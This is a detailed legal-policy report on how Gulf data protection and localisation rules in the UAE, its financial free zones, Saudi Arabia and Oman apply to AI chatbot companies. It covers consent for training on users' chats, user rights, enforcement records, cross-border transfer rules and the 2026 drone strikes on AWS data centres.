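On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a body that will take over the Data Office's functions. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, calls it the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, while Morgan Lewis calls it the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. The body merges the Data Office with the government's AI office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator. It reports to the Cabinet and is chaired by Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence.

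It is still uncertain whether the Authority will police private companies. The announcement describes a compliance role only across federal bodies, and most of the other functions it lists concern AI strategy, government data and digital services. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data* (2026) noted that the Authority's practical importance would depend on whether it received rulemaking, supervisory or enforcement powers. But the Authority inherits the Data Office's functions, which included investigating compliance with the data protection law. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE's New AI and Data Regulator Raises Compliance Stakes for Businesses*, which summarises a report by the business news site AGBI, describes the Authority as overseeing the law and says no schedule of fines exists yet.

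Morgan Lewis expected the Authority to finish the regulations, but warned that AI governance and digital government might take priority over data protection at first. That warning looks justified so far, since the Authority had made no visible progress on the regulations by early December 2026. The government issued a decree-law that month on how federal bodies may use AI, but it exempts private companies and free zones, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026).

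The merger also gives one minister two conflicting jobs. The Authority is supposed to raise the digital economy's share of national output, but if it enforces the data protection law, it will also have to restrain the companies driving that growth. A strict rule on training AI on users' chats would be awkward for a government that wants to attract AI developers. However, a minister who already deals with those developers may get answers from them more easily than an obscure data office would.

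### Free zones that do sanction companies

Both free-zone commissioners issue decisions, impose sanctions and publish guidance, and Morgan Lewis suggests that the new federal authority should learn from them. However, Chambers records few cases, and the only fine amount it gives is small. In May 2024 the ADGM commissioner fined Okadoc Technologies, which runs a doctor-booking app, $20,000 for failing to comply with a person's request for the data it held about them. The company lacked adequate processes for recognising and handling such requests. In June 2023 the commissioner had found against VentureRock Global over poor data security, which it attributed to human error, inadequate training and a lack of proper policies.

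The Okadoc case is fairly similar to the lupus question because the company handled information about people's medical appointments. It concerned one person's request, a kind of complaint that users on the mainland have nowhere to take. A $20,000 fine wouldn't trouble a frontier developer. ADGM's maximum fine of $28 million might get more attention, though the commissioner's fines in the cases Chambers lists are far smaller.

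On 15 July 2025, the DIFC amended its law to widen its scope, strengthen enforcement and expand individuals' rights (Christie, 2025, *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law*). People can now sue in the DIFC Courts for compensation if a breach of the law harms them. In either zone, several people with the same grievance can also complain jointly to the commissioner. Chambers had found no court decisions by March 2026, so it is still unclear how a judge would value the harm from a leaked or misused chat.

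### Regulation 10

The DIFC is the only one of these jurisdictions with a data protection rule specifically for AI. It added Regulation 10 to its data protection regulations in late 2023, drawing on OECD guidelines and on British and EU data protection law, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026). The rule covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, meaning machine-based systems that process personal data and produce output from it, whether they pursue purposes set by a human or work out their own within limits set by a human. Chatbots clearly qualify, as do AI agents that decide which of a user's files to open.

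Regulation 10 divides responsibility between a deployer, which uses the system or has it run for its benefit, and an operator, which runs it on the deployer's behalf. These roles roughly match those of controller and processor.

- **Notice.** People must receive a clear notice when they first use the service. It has to explain that the system processes data without a human directing each step, what purposes humans have set for it, what limits apply to any purposes it sets itself, and what it produces.
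- **Design.** The system must be fair, transparent, secure and accountable, and the company must be able to show this.
- **High-risk processing.** A company needs to meet the commissioner's audit and certification requirements before it uses a system for processing that poses a high risk to people, such as handling a large amount of health data. The system may then pursue only purposes that humans have set or approved.
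- **Autonomous Systems Officer.** For high-risk processing, the company must also appoint an officer whose status and tasks resemble those of a data protection officer.

According to the technology site Noqta (2026), full enforcement of Regulation 10 began only on 1 January 2026, and fines start at $25,000 per violation. No fines issued under the regulation have been published so far.

In June 2026, six months into full enforcement of Regulation 10, the DIFC opened a 30-day consultation on amending it. The amendments would clarify when systems need certification and what the Autonomous Systems Officer does, according to the DIFC press release carried in Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026). A new Regulation 11 would cover accreditation and certification, and would let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. The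 consultation closed on 18 July, the date given in Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026). In August Noqta described the proposals as moving to the next stage of the legislative process. The DIFC does not appear to have enacted them since, so the 2023 version of Regulation 10 still applies.

### The same question to a company in the DIFC

Suppose the woman with lupus still lives on the mainland but uses a different chatbot, which a start-up incorporated in the DIFC has built on a foreign developer's model. The DIFC's law protects her because the start-up is incorporated there, no matter where it processes her question.

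The start-up is the controller, or the deployer under Regulation 10, and the foreign developer is its processor. Unlike a company under the federal law, the start-up can't rely on its contract with her, because Chambers doesn't list performance of a contract among the grounds for processing health data in the DIFC. It would need her explicit consent and would have to show her the Regulation 10 notice when she first opened the app. If many of its users asked about their health, the start-up would probably also need certification and an Autonomous Systems Officer, a heavy burden for a small company.

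If the start-up then ignored her request for a copy of her data, she could complain to the commissioner, who can investigate, order the company to comply and fine it. She could also seek compensation in the DIFC Courts if she had suffered damage. On the mainland, she would have no such recourse if a foreign chatbot company ignored the same request.

As with the hospital's app, the rules can affect the foreign developer only through its customer. The start-up has to know how the underlying model handles personal data to pass certification, and it needs the developer to delete its copy of the data to honour an erasure request. A developer that wants business from DIFC banks and start-ups has a reason to document its systems and agree to these terms, but it could leave the free version unchanged.

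Opening an office in the DIFC probably wouldn't change this either. If the local company only sold subscriptions to businesses, while the American parent still contracted with consumers and decided what happened to their chats, the parent would remain the controller of those chats. Unless the commissioner could show that the parent was processing them inside the district, the woman using the free version would still come under the federal law.

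## What does Saudi Arabia's data protection law require, and how is it enforced?

Of the three countries, only Saudi Arabia appears to have punished organisations under its national data protection law. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) announced 48 decisions for 2025 and another batch in June 2026. It did not name the organisations, and nothing in the announcements suggests that any of them was a foreign chatbot company. The law is less strict than Oman's for such a company, which can answer a woman's question about lupus without a permit but needs her explicit consent to train a model on what she wrote.

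### A suspended law, and a softer one

King Salman issued Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law as Royal Decree M/19 on 16 September 2021. An early briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie said the law would take effect on 23 March 2022, with a further year for companies to comply. It didn't take effect then, and O'Connell's *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection Law* describes it as "essentially suspended". The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) consulted on changes in late 2022, and a second royal decree, M/148, amended the law on 27 March 2023. Akin Gump's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Approves Amendments to Personal Data Protection Law* counts 27 amendments.

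Most of the important changes helped companies. The original law relied mainly on consent, while the amended one also lets companies process ordinary personal data for their legitimate interests, as Pinsent Masons' *New Saudi data protection regime takes effect* explains. According to Baker McKenzie's *New amendments have been introduced to the Personal Data Protection Law*, companies also gained more room to collect data from third parties, reuse it for a new purpose and disclose it. The amendments loosened the rules on sending data abroad and removed the prison term for breaking them. They also dropped the 2021 law's requirements that controllers register and that foreign controllers appoint a licensed representative in the kingdom.

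SDAIA published the implementing regulation (the Saudi name for executive regulations) on 7 September 2023. The law took effect a week later, according to Saudi Gazette's *Personal Data Protection Law and its executive regulations come into force* (2023). Companies had until 14 September 2024 to comply. Full enforcement began three years after the first decree, compared with four years in Oman.

### Residents, wherever the company is

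Article 2 applies the law to processing inside the kingdom and to processing abroad of data about "individuals residing in the Kingdom", in the investment ministry's English text (MISA, *Personal Data Protection Law*, 2025). A chatbot company in San Francisco with users in Riyadh therefore falls under the law, even if it has no office in the kingdom and doesn't advertise there. The law also protects data about dead people if it could identify them or a relative, which would include many questions users ask a chatbot about a late father's illness.

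When personal data is processed abroad, Saudi law protects the kingdom's residents, even while they are travelling, whereas Omani law protects anyone who is in Oman. An Indonesian pilgrim in Mecca who asks a chatbot about her medicine may not be protected if the chatbot processes her data abroad, unless SDAIA treats collecting text from a phone in the kingdom as processing there. That would be a reasonable reading, and it matters because millions of foreign pilgrims visit the kingdom each year.

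A foreign company doesn't have to appoint a representative in Saudi Arabia, whereas the GDPR requires most foreign companies in the same position to name one in the EU whom regulators can contact. Article 33 of the Saudi law instead makes SDAIA responsible for choosing tools to monitor companies abroad and defining procedures to enforce the law against them. SDAIA doesn't appear to have published any such procedures.

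### Answering the question and training on it

The law requires consent for processing personal data, with four exceptions in Article 6. One covers processing "in implementation of a previous agreement" with the person. For example, if a woman with lupus accepts an AI company's terms before typing a question, the company can answer it, and probably keep it in her chat history, without asking her again.

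This exception seems to apply even to health data, because Article 6 excludes sensitive data only from the exception for legitimate interests. Under Article 11 of *The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023), consent must be explicit when processing involves sensitive data. A stricter reader could take this to rule out the exception, but Article 11 is about the form consent takes when a company relies on it. SDAIA would also struggle to cancel, by regulation, an exception that a royal decree created.

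A developer would probably prefer to rely on legitimate interests for training, as OpenAI does for European consumers' chats. The Saudi regulation allows this if the purpose is lawful, the processing doesn't harm the person's interests, they would reasonably expect it, and the data isn't sensitive. The developer must also write an assessment beforehand. A developer could try relying on legitimate interests for a Saudi user's recipe, but not for the lupus question, because health data is sensitive.

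Sensitive data also includes religious belief, so removing medical chats would still leave sensitive data in the training set. A user who asks how to make up a missed day of Ramadan fasting reveals her religion. Filtering out every such message would discard a large share of what people in the kingdom type, so asking every user for explicit consent would be simpler.

The company must ask for consent separately for each purpose, explain the purpose clearly and keep proof of the answer. Under Article 7 of the law, it can't make consent a condition of the service unless the service is directly related to the processing, so it probably can't withhold answers from people who refuse to let it train on their data. Explicit consent must also show acceptance in a way "that cannot be interpreted otherwise". A training setting that is on by default fails that test, as it would in the UAE. If the user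 is a child, a guardian must consent, and the company must take steps to verify the guardianship.

The regulation may go further and prohibit training on her question even if she agrees. Article 26 limits the processing of health data to the minimum necessary to provide health care or health insurance, and training a general-purpose chatbot provides neither. The rest of the article is plainly about hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so I don't expect it to restrict developers much, but SDAIA could use it against them.

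Developers can avoid these rules by anonymising chats first, but the regulation requires them to ensure that re-identification is impossible, so, as in Oman, removing names won't always be enough.

Scanning chats for abuse is easier to justify. The regulation lists network and information security among legitimate interests, though a company can't rely on legitimate interests when a chat contains sensitive data. Article 10 of the law also lets a company reuse data when necessary to protect public safety or someone's life or health, which would cover much the same monitoring as the exceptions in the UAE's law.

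Article 10 also allows companies to collect data from public sources, and the regulation requires them to check that the collection is lawful. It is unclear whether this removes the need for consent, because public data isn't among the exceptions in Article 6. If it doesn't, a developer that trains on a woman's public blog about lupus needs her explicit consent, which would be very hard to get when copying billions of pages.

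In early 2024, SDAIA also published guidelines on generative AI, with one version for government staff and another for the public. They urge caution about entering personal or sensitive information into these tools. The advice is sensible, but it leaves users to protect themselves, and the guidelines carry no penalties of their own for companies that keep what users type.

### What a user can demand

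A user can ask what the company holds about her, get a copy in a common electronic format, have errors corrected and have her data destroyed. The company has 30 days to act and can take 30 more if the work is disproportionate or she has made several requests. It can refuse requests that are repetitive, clearly unfounded or disproportionately difficult. As in Oman, it could almost certainly use that last ground to refuse a request to retrain a model without her chat.

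If she asks for a chat to be destroyed, the company must destroy every copy, including backups, and ask anyone who received the data from it to do the same. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, which fits this rule better than Oman's duty to erase "immediately". A foreign court order to keep chats is harder to reconcile with this duty. Article 18 requires a company to keep data that is "closely related" to a case before a judicial authority, but a question about lupus has nothing to do with a newspaper's copyright claim. A company under an order like the American one of 2025 would have to argue that the order is a legal basis for keeping her chat.

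She can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be at least as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. Saudi law also requires explicit consent before a company makes decisions by automated processing alone, so a company whose filter closed her account without that consent may have broken the law. Even then, she has no general right to have a person review the decision. Oman and the UAE both provide that right in some form.

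Her right to compensation is stronger. Article 40 lets anyone harmed by a violation ask a court for compensation for material or moral damage, so she could claim for distress if a leak exposed her illness. To collect from a company with no Saudi assets, she would probably have to ask a foreign court to recognise the judgment.

### Breaches, officers and registration

A company must report a data breach to SDAIA within 72 hours of learning of it if the breach could harm people or their data. It must also tell affected users without undue delay, in simple language. SDAIA explained the steps in an October 2024 guide, summarised in DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2024).

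A chatbot company would also have to write an impact assessment before processing sensitive data, and the regulation also requires one for continuous, large-scale processing that uses new technologies. The company needs a data protection officer if its core activity is processing sensitive data or if its main activities require regular, large-scale monitoring of people. A developer could argue that its core activity is answering questions, even if some contain sensitive data, but this argument is weaker if the product remembers past conversations and scans new ones. The officer can be an outside contractor, and the regulation doesn't require the officer to live in the kingdom.

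The 2023 amendments removed the general duty to register, but the law still lets SDAIA keep a national register of controllers and decide who must join it. In April 2025 SDAIA proposed adding registration criteria to the regulation, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It consulted on amendments again from 6 October to 5 November 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments* lists no adoption after either round. The newer draft would also clarify the rules on storing personal data, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan.

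Registered controllers already face closer supervision. In July 2026 SDAIA was sending them a form to collect evidence of how they gather, process, store and protect data, according to Clyde & Co's *The Saudi Personal Data Protection Law Compliance Verification Form* (2026). A foreign developer that has never registered presumably won't receive the form.

### Committees and penalties

Committees under SDAIA decide most cases. Each has at least three members, including a technical specialist and a legal adviser. The committees can issue a warning or a fine of up to 5 million Saudi riyals (SAR), about $1.3 million, and can double the fine for a repeat violation. A&O Shearman's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law* describes the limit as per violation. The Saudi law, like Oman's, doesn't make clear whether each affected user counts as a separate violation.

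These fines are far larger than Oman's administrative fines, but even a doubled one, at under $3 million, is small for a frontier developer.

An accused organisation has five days to respond through an electronic platform, and its representative must upload proof of authority before seeing the statement of claim, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). A company without a Saudi lawyer could easily miss this deadline. The organisation can appeal to a court within 60 days of being notified of the decision.

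Under Article 36, SDAIA's president has the power to form the committees, and the president or a delegate must approve their decisions, although Clyde & Co calls the committees independent. SDAIA reports directly to the prime minister, according to Mondaq's *THE DIGITAL ECONOMY POLICY AND SDAIA'S ROLE*, and leads the kingdom's effort to attract AI investment. The court appeal is therefore the main outside check on a decision to fine a company, and there is no obvious check on a decision not to act against one.

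The only offence that carries a prison term is unlawfully disclosing or publishing sensitive data to harm the person or for personal gain. The penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine of up to SAR 3 million (about $800,000), or both. Public prosecutors bring these cases before a court, which can double the fine for a repeat offender. A contractor who read the woman's chat during a quality review and sold it to a gossip account could be guilty of this offence. A company that only trained a model on the chat without her consent would go before a committee instead.

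### Decisions without names

In *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, the lawyers Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) found limited public information about any fines. By mid-January 2026, SDAIA had announced the 48 decisions. The news site Akhbaar24 carried the newspaper Okaz's report of the later batch on 29 June 2026.

| | Announced by January 2026 | Announced in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 48 | Not given |
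| Penalties | No breakdown | Fines and warnings |
| Violations | Processing without a legal basis, unlawful disclosure, weak security, marketing without consent | Marketing without explicit consent, weak security, late breach reports, poor handling of users' requests, no data protection officer |
| Names of organisations | None | None |
| Size of fines | Not given | Not given |

SDAIA hasn't published a breakdown by sector either. In *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, Alsubaie describes retail, telecommunications and financial services as sectors where marketing without consent is common, but that doesn't show how many of the 48 decisions concerned them.

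The unnamed organisations probably don't include a foreign AI company. The violations are typical of businesses that send too many promotional messages and protect their databases badly, and the announced categories don't include AI or training on users' data. A fine against a well-known American developer would also have been hard to keep secret, although a private warning would not.

The announcements show that SDAIA has repeatedly taken cases through to a penalty. Some of the penalised organisations have probably changed their practices, but other companies can't estimate their own risk because they don't know how many of the 48 decisions were fines, how large the fines were or how many complaints SDAIA received. Law firms have responded by urging clients to review their compliance, which suggests that the warning is spreading, though the firms also have a financial interest in selling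 those reviews.

Saudi law allows enforcement decisions to be made public. Under Article 38, a committee can order an offender to pay for a summary of the decision in a local newspaper once the time for appeals has passed, but no such notice appears to have surfaced. Abu Dhabi's ADGM, by contrast, named Okadoc and gave the size of its fine and the reason for it, which is more useful to other medical apps than all 48 Saudi decisions. Foreign developers can learn from SDAIA that unsolicited marketing is risky, but no published Saudi decision addresses AI training settings that are on by default.

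## Must personal data stay inside the country?

None of the three national data protection laws has a general requirement that companies store personal data in the country, so a chatbot company may answer users in Muscat, Abu Dhabi or Riyadh from servers in Texas if it meets certain conditions. Stricter rules cover government, banking and hospital data. Those rules became more controversial in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain and customers lost access to data they had stored nowhere else.

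### Bans, conditions and local copies

An export ban keeps data in the country unless an authority makes an exception. A conditional transfer rule lets data leave once the company has met a condition, such as getting the person's consent or signing a contract with the recipient. A local copy rule requires the company to keep one copy in the country but allows others elsewhere.

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, so a conditional transfer rule doesn't count. People often use the term for all of these rules, which makes the Gulf's general laws sound stricter than they are. The type of rule matters most for backups. A hospital under an export ban needs permission to keep a spare copy in Frankfurt, but one under a local copy rule doesn't.

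### Oman: consent and a self-assessment

Article 23 of Oman's data protection law lets a controller send personal data abroad under conditions that the executive regulations set. According to PwC, the main condition is the person's explicit consent. The controller doesn't need consent to transfer data under a treaty that Oman has signed, or to transfer data it has anonymised. Decree found the second exception odd, because anonymised data isn't personal data.

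The contract exception to consent applies to Article 10 but not to the transfer rule. On a literal reading, a chatbot company could rely on its contract with a user to answer her question, but would still need her explicit consent to send the question out of Oman.

The ministry doesn't have to approve transfers, and it keeps no list of permitted or forbidden countries. The company must check that the recipient protects the data at least as well as Omani law does. Its written assessment, which the ministry can ask to see, has to cover how sensitive the data is, how often it will be sent, which countries it may pass through and what could go wrong. Regulators elsewhere usually judge foreign countries' protection themselves, as Clyde & Co's *Oman issues Executive Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2024) points out. Oman's approach saves the ministry a lot of work, but it leaves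 the judgement to the party that wants the transfer. It also suits American developers, because the United States has no general federal privacy law and might well fail a test of its legal system, while a single American company can promise to meet Omani standards.

Breaking these rules carries the heaviest fines in the law. Article 29 sets them at OMR 100,000 to 500,000, or about $260,000 to $1.3 million. The minimum is five times the largest fine for processing health data without a permit.

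Article 23 also prohibits a controller from transferring data abroad if it processed that data in violation of the law, or if the transfer would harm the person. This could make small breaches expensive. A company that processed the question about lupus without a permit would be fined at most OMR 20,000 for that. If it had also moved the question to a server abroad, the fine for the transfer would be at least OMR 100,000. Any failure to get valid consent could also become a transfer offence if the data was sent abroad.

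The wording leaves the company a defence. Omani law uses two Arabic words, which Decree translates as "transport" and "transfer", and the prohibition contains only the first. Decree's translators suspect that "transport" means physically moving data from one data centre to another, while "transfer" means sending it digitally without removing it from its source. If they are right, a company that never held the question in Oman hasn't transported it. But the two words have no settled technical difference, and I wouldn't expect a company to rest its whole defence on the translators' guess.

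### The UAE: articles without regulations

Article 22 of the UAE's federal data protection law allows transfers to countries that have adequate data protection legislation or a data protection agreement with the UAE. The Emirates Data Office was supposed to approve these cases, but it never became fully operational, so there is no federal list of approved countries. The United States would be a weak candidate for such a list because adequacy depends on the destination's legislation.

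Article 23 of the federal law allows transfers abroad by other routes. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists binding safeguards that hold the recipient to UAE standards, the person's express consent, legal proceedings, a contract with the person or for their benefit, judicial cooperation and the public interest. The contract route covers sending a user's question abroad to be answered. It wouldn't cover a separate transfer to train a model, which would need consent or a safeguard.

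All these routes depend on executive regulations that have not been issued, and there is no fine for ignoring the routes. Chambers reports that many corporate groups have voluntarily adopted European-style transfer contracts in the meantime, in the expectation that regulators will view this favourably later. This makes sense for a bank that plans to stay in Dubai, but a foreign company with no office there has less reason to do it.

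The two financial free zones do have working transfer rules. Their commissioners recognise places with adequate protection and accept standard contract clauses for the rest. In 2023 the DIFC commissioner recognised California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, which helps DIFC start-ups that send their users' questions to those developers. However, California's privacy act gives rights only to California residents. Data moving between the mainland and either zone also counts as a cross-border transfer, according to Chambers, even within the same city.

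### Saudi Arabia: from near-ban to conditions

The 2021 version of Saudi Arabia's data protection law allowed personal data to leave the country only in narrow cases, and offenders could face up to a year in prison. The 2023 amendments allow transfers that meet certain conditions.

Under the amended Article 29, a company may send personal data out of Saudi Arabia for listed purposes, such as performing an obligation to which the data's subject is a party. The transfer must not harm national security or the country's vital interests, the destination must offer adequate protection, and the company may send only the minimum needed. These conditions don't apply in an emergency that threatens someone's life or health.

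A separate regulation, which SDAIA published in 2023 and revised in 2024, sets the detailed rules for transfers. SDAIA is responsible for deciding which countries protect data adequately. A company can send data to a country SDAIA hasn't approved if it uses SDAIA's standard contract, binding rules within its corporate group or an approved certification. It must then assess the risks in writing. It must also do so when it sends sensitive data abroad continuously or on a large scale, such as the health questions a popular chatbot receives every day.

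By the end of 2025 SDAIA had issued the standard contracts but no list of approved countries, so American companies had to use the other routes. Unlawful transfers now fall under the law's general penalties, and the maximum for a first violation is almost the same as Oman's maximum.

| | Oman | UAE (federal law) | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ways to send data to the United States | Explicit consent and the company's own assessment | Consent, safeguards or a contract with the person | Standard contract and risk assessment |
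| Who judges protection abroad | The company | Emirates Data Office, which never fully opened | SDAIA |
| List of approved countries | None, by design | None | None by the end of 2025 |
| Fine for an unlawful transfer | $260,000–1.3 million | None set | Up to $1.3 million, doubled for repeats |

### When the user sends the data herself

All these rules assume someone in the country is exporting data. When a hospital in Riyadh sends records to a cloud company in Virginia, the hospital is the exporter. When someone types a question into a foreign consumer AI service on her own phone, it goes straight to the company, with no local organization sending it.

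European regulators have decided that this is not a transfer under the GDPR. The company must obey the rest of the GDPR if it serves people in Europe, but it doesn't need a transfer contract, since there is no exporter to sign one with. Parts of Oman's regulations fit that reading, because the assessment is about an "external processing party", which implies that the controller and recipient are different organisations.

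The UAE's definition of cross-border processing includes any processing of personal data outside the country. Saudi law defines a transfer as moving personal data from one place to another for processing, without mentioning an exporter. Under these definitions, a chatbot company that collects data directly from users and processes it abroad must satisfy the transfer rules. That is difficult in Saudi Arabia because a standard contract needs two parties, and the company can't sign one with itself. It could perhaps have two of its subsidiaries sign one, or argue that only a later transfer, from its first server to another company, counts.

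This question decides whether the transfer rules matter for consumer chatbots. Under the European reading, Oman's heaviest fines are mostly irrelevant to the free version of ChatGPT. Otherwise, almost every foreign app used in the Gulf needs transfer paperwork that few are likely to have.

### Health, bank and government data in the UAE

The rule for hospitals is much simpler. Under Article 13 of Federal Law 2 of 2019, health information about services delivered in the UAE may not be stored, processed, generated or transferred outside the country unless the health authority, together with the health ministry, has made an exception. A 2021 ministerial decision lists exceptions, including some for insurance claims, research and wearable devices. The fine for a breach is 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000).

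The words "processed" and "generated" make the rule broader than a limit on storage alone. If a Sharjah hospital builds a chatbot for its patients, it has to run the model in the UAE as well as store the chats there, because reading a patient's question about her lupus and writing an answer is processing. Some AI companies sell business customers a local option for storage, processing or both. The health law probably doesn't cover general chatbots, so the same patient could type the same question into a free one on her phone and have it processed in Texas.

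The UAE central bank's outsourcing regulation, Circular 14 of 2021, requires banks to keep their main record of customers' confidential data in the country. A foreign bank's branch can comply by keeping a local copy that it updates at least daily. According to Chambers' *Customer Data Protection in the UAE Banking Sector*, outsourcing contracts must also give the central bank and its agents access.

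The UAE localises more than health data. Chambers' general guide says otherwise, but it also describes rules requiring providers of services for smart meters, cars and similar connected devices to keep the government's secret, sensitive and confidential data in the country. Under the same rules, comparable data about individuals and businesses should also stay, though it may leave if the destination offers equivalent security. A 2013 Cabinet resolution also restricts how federal bodies store information externally.

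The UAE may have further rules that outsiders can't read. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws* (2025) says the country regulates cybersecurity through sector policies and standards, some of which the authorities don't routinely publish. It also said a separate regulation on government data was expected. A foreign developer may therefore learn about a localisation rule only when a government customer puts it in a contract.

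### Government, bank and cloud data in Saudi Arabia

Saudi cloud rules protect government data most strongly. The communications regulator's framework, first issued in 2018, bars providers and customers from moving the most protected content out of the kingdom, even temporarily for caching or backup, unless Saudi law expressly allows it. The National Cybersecurity Authority's 2018 controls also required government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to host their information inside the kingdom. The authority's 2024 revision dropped that requirement and left the matter to other rules.

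Under the Saudi central bank's 2017 cybersecurity framework, banks should in principle use only cloud services located in Saudi Arabia and need the central bank's explicit approval to use any abroad. A Riyadh bank that wants a customer chatbot must therefore find a model that runs in the kingdom or get permission to use one abroad.

### Oman's four levels

Oman's rules are the most systematic, at least on paper. In September 2024 its Telecommunications Regulatory Authority issued a regulation on cloud services and data centres that sorts customers' content into four levels of security:

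| Level | Whose content | Rule for sending it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-sensitive content of individuals and private bodies | Notify the customer, and get consent if the content may be affected |
| 2 | Sensitive content of individuals and private bodies | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Ordinary government content, and energy, water and insurance companies | The telecoms regulator's approval |
| 4 | Highly sensitive government content, and banks, financial firms and health institutions | The telecoms regulator's approval |

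The level therefore depends partly on who holds the content. A patient's question in a Muscat hospital's cloud system is level 4 because the hospital is a health institution, and the question can't leave the country without approval. If the patient is the cloud customer, the same question is level 2 because it is an individual's sensitive content. A customer can ask for stricter treatment, or for a lower level if the regulator agrees.

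Article 16 of the regulation requires data centre operators to get approval before moving "any data" out of Oman, whatever its level. Article 12 lets cloud providers move content at levels 1 and 2 without that approval. A company that runs both a cloud service and the data centre under it has to obey both articles, so Article 12's looser rule may help it little. The regulator can warn a provider, fine it, or suspend or cancel its permit.

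Government bodies are subject to an extra rule, Circular 6/2024, which emphasises processing personal data inside Oman. Trowers & Hamlins reports that they need prior approval from the national cyber defence centre to send it abroad.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

Saudi Arabia has also proposed the opposite of localisation. In April 2025 the communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign states and companies could keep data in the kingdom while another state's law governed it. Lawyers call such places "data embassies", by analogy with diplomatic missions. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

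- **Private hub.** A foreign government stores its own data in a Saudi facility, under an agreement between the two states.
- **Extended hub.** A company operates the facility under a similar agreement and serves customers under the foreign state's law.
- **Virtual hub.** A provider in the kingdom hosts customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities have designated, and that state's courts can issue orders about it.

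The consultation closed in May 2025, and at the end of that year the law was still a draft.

The idea has precedents. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of its most important state registers in a Luxembourg data centre, so that its government could survive an invasion. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which a foreign customer's own national law governs what it stores with Bahraini cloud providers. Saudi Arabia's motive is commercial. It has land and energy for far more computing than its own residents need, and foreign customers are more likely to rent it if they don't have to worry about Saudi law.

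The draft would offer foreign customers a way to avoid Saudi law, but it would give a woman in Riyadh no new right over a question she sends abroad. It would also weaken one argument for localisation, because a state that expects foreigners to avoid its legal control can hardly treat that control as harmless for its own residents' data.

### What localisation gains and costs

The best argument for keeping personal data in the country is legal control. Saudi regulators can inspect a data center in Riyadh and suspend the company that runs it, and Saudi courts can seize the machines, but they cannot do this in Texas. Even in Riyadh, that control does not always extend to the data itself. If the operator is American, its headquarters may hold the encryption keys, and American law may still apply to it.

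The investment case for keeping data in the country is more mixed. Requiring hospitals, banks and ministries to buy local computing guarantees customers for whoever builds a data centre, which could matter a great deal in Oman. But in such a small market, the guarantee may produce only one expensive supplier.

For chatbots, speed is the weakest argument for keeping data inside the country. Light in a fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Muscat to Frankfurt and back, and about 130 milliseconds to Texas and back, though real routes are slower. A chatbot often spends several seconds writing its answer, so few users would notice the difference, except perhaps in a spoken conversation.

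However, localisation makes companies pay for duplicate systems. Banks in the Gulf already complain that they must replicate their data warehouses in each country, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, modelled strict localisation and related rules in seven economies and estimated losses of 0.1% to 1.7% of GDP. Its position on trade is a reason for caution, and the estimates predate chatbots, but it is hard to dispute that such rules cause economic losses.

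Storing chats inside the country is cheap, but running a frontier model there is expensive because it takes many specialised chips, which stand idle if there are too few users. A developer may respond to a localisation rule by offering an older model in that country, leaving out features that depend on systems elsewhere, or not offering the service. A general localisation rule in Oman would probably leave residents with worse chatbots than people in the UAE have, or push them towards products that don't comply with it.

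### The strikes of March 2026

The physical risk to data centres was mostly hypothetical until Iran attacked the Gulf states with drones and missiles, after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader on 28 February 2026. Fintech News reported that drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE and that another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The impacts damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage.

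The outages quickly reached ordinary customers. *Banking app outages hit customers* (O'Donnell, 2026) lists the affected companies as the banks ADCB and Emirates NBD, the taxi and delivery app Careem, and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay. The news service EnterpriseAM, which AWS hosted in the UAE, was offline for more than a day and recovered by using a backup in another jurisdiction. Unlike a news site, a bank needs permission to keep a backup in another jurisdiction.

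The UAE's central bank responded within days by issuing short-term certificates that let banks move some data to foreign data centres, according to Semafor. Unlock Blockchain, citing banking executives, reported that banks could also ask to put disaster recovery systems abroad, but the central bank judged each request separately and made no permanent change. Hadef & Partners advised companies to choose destinations that the DIFC and ADGM already recognise, such as the UK or EU countries, and said that in its experience UAE regulators answer such requests promptly.

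Prompt permission to send data abroad helps only if the data still exists. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS told customers in mid-September that it could not restore anything held only in one of its three UAE zones, or anything held only in Bahrain. The Bahrain damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS designs its regional services to withstand, according to *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026).

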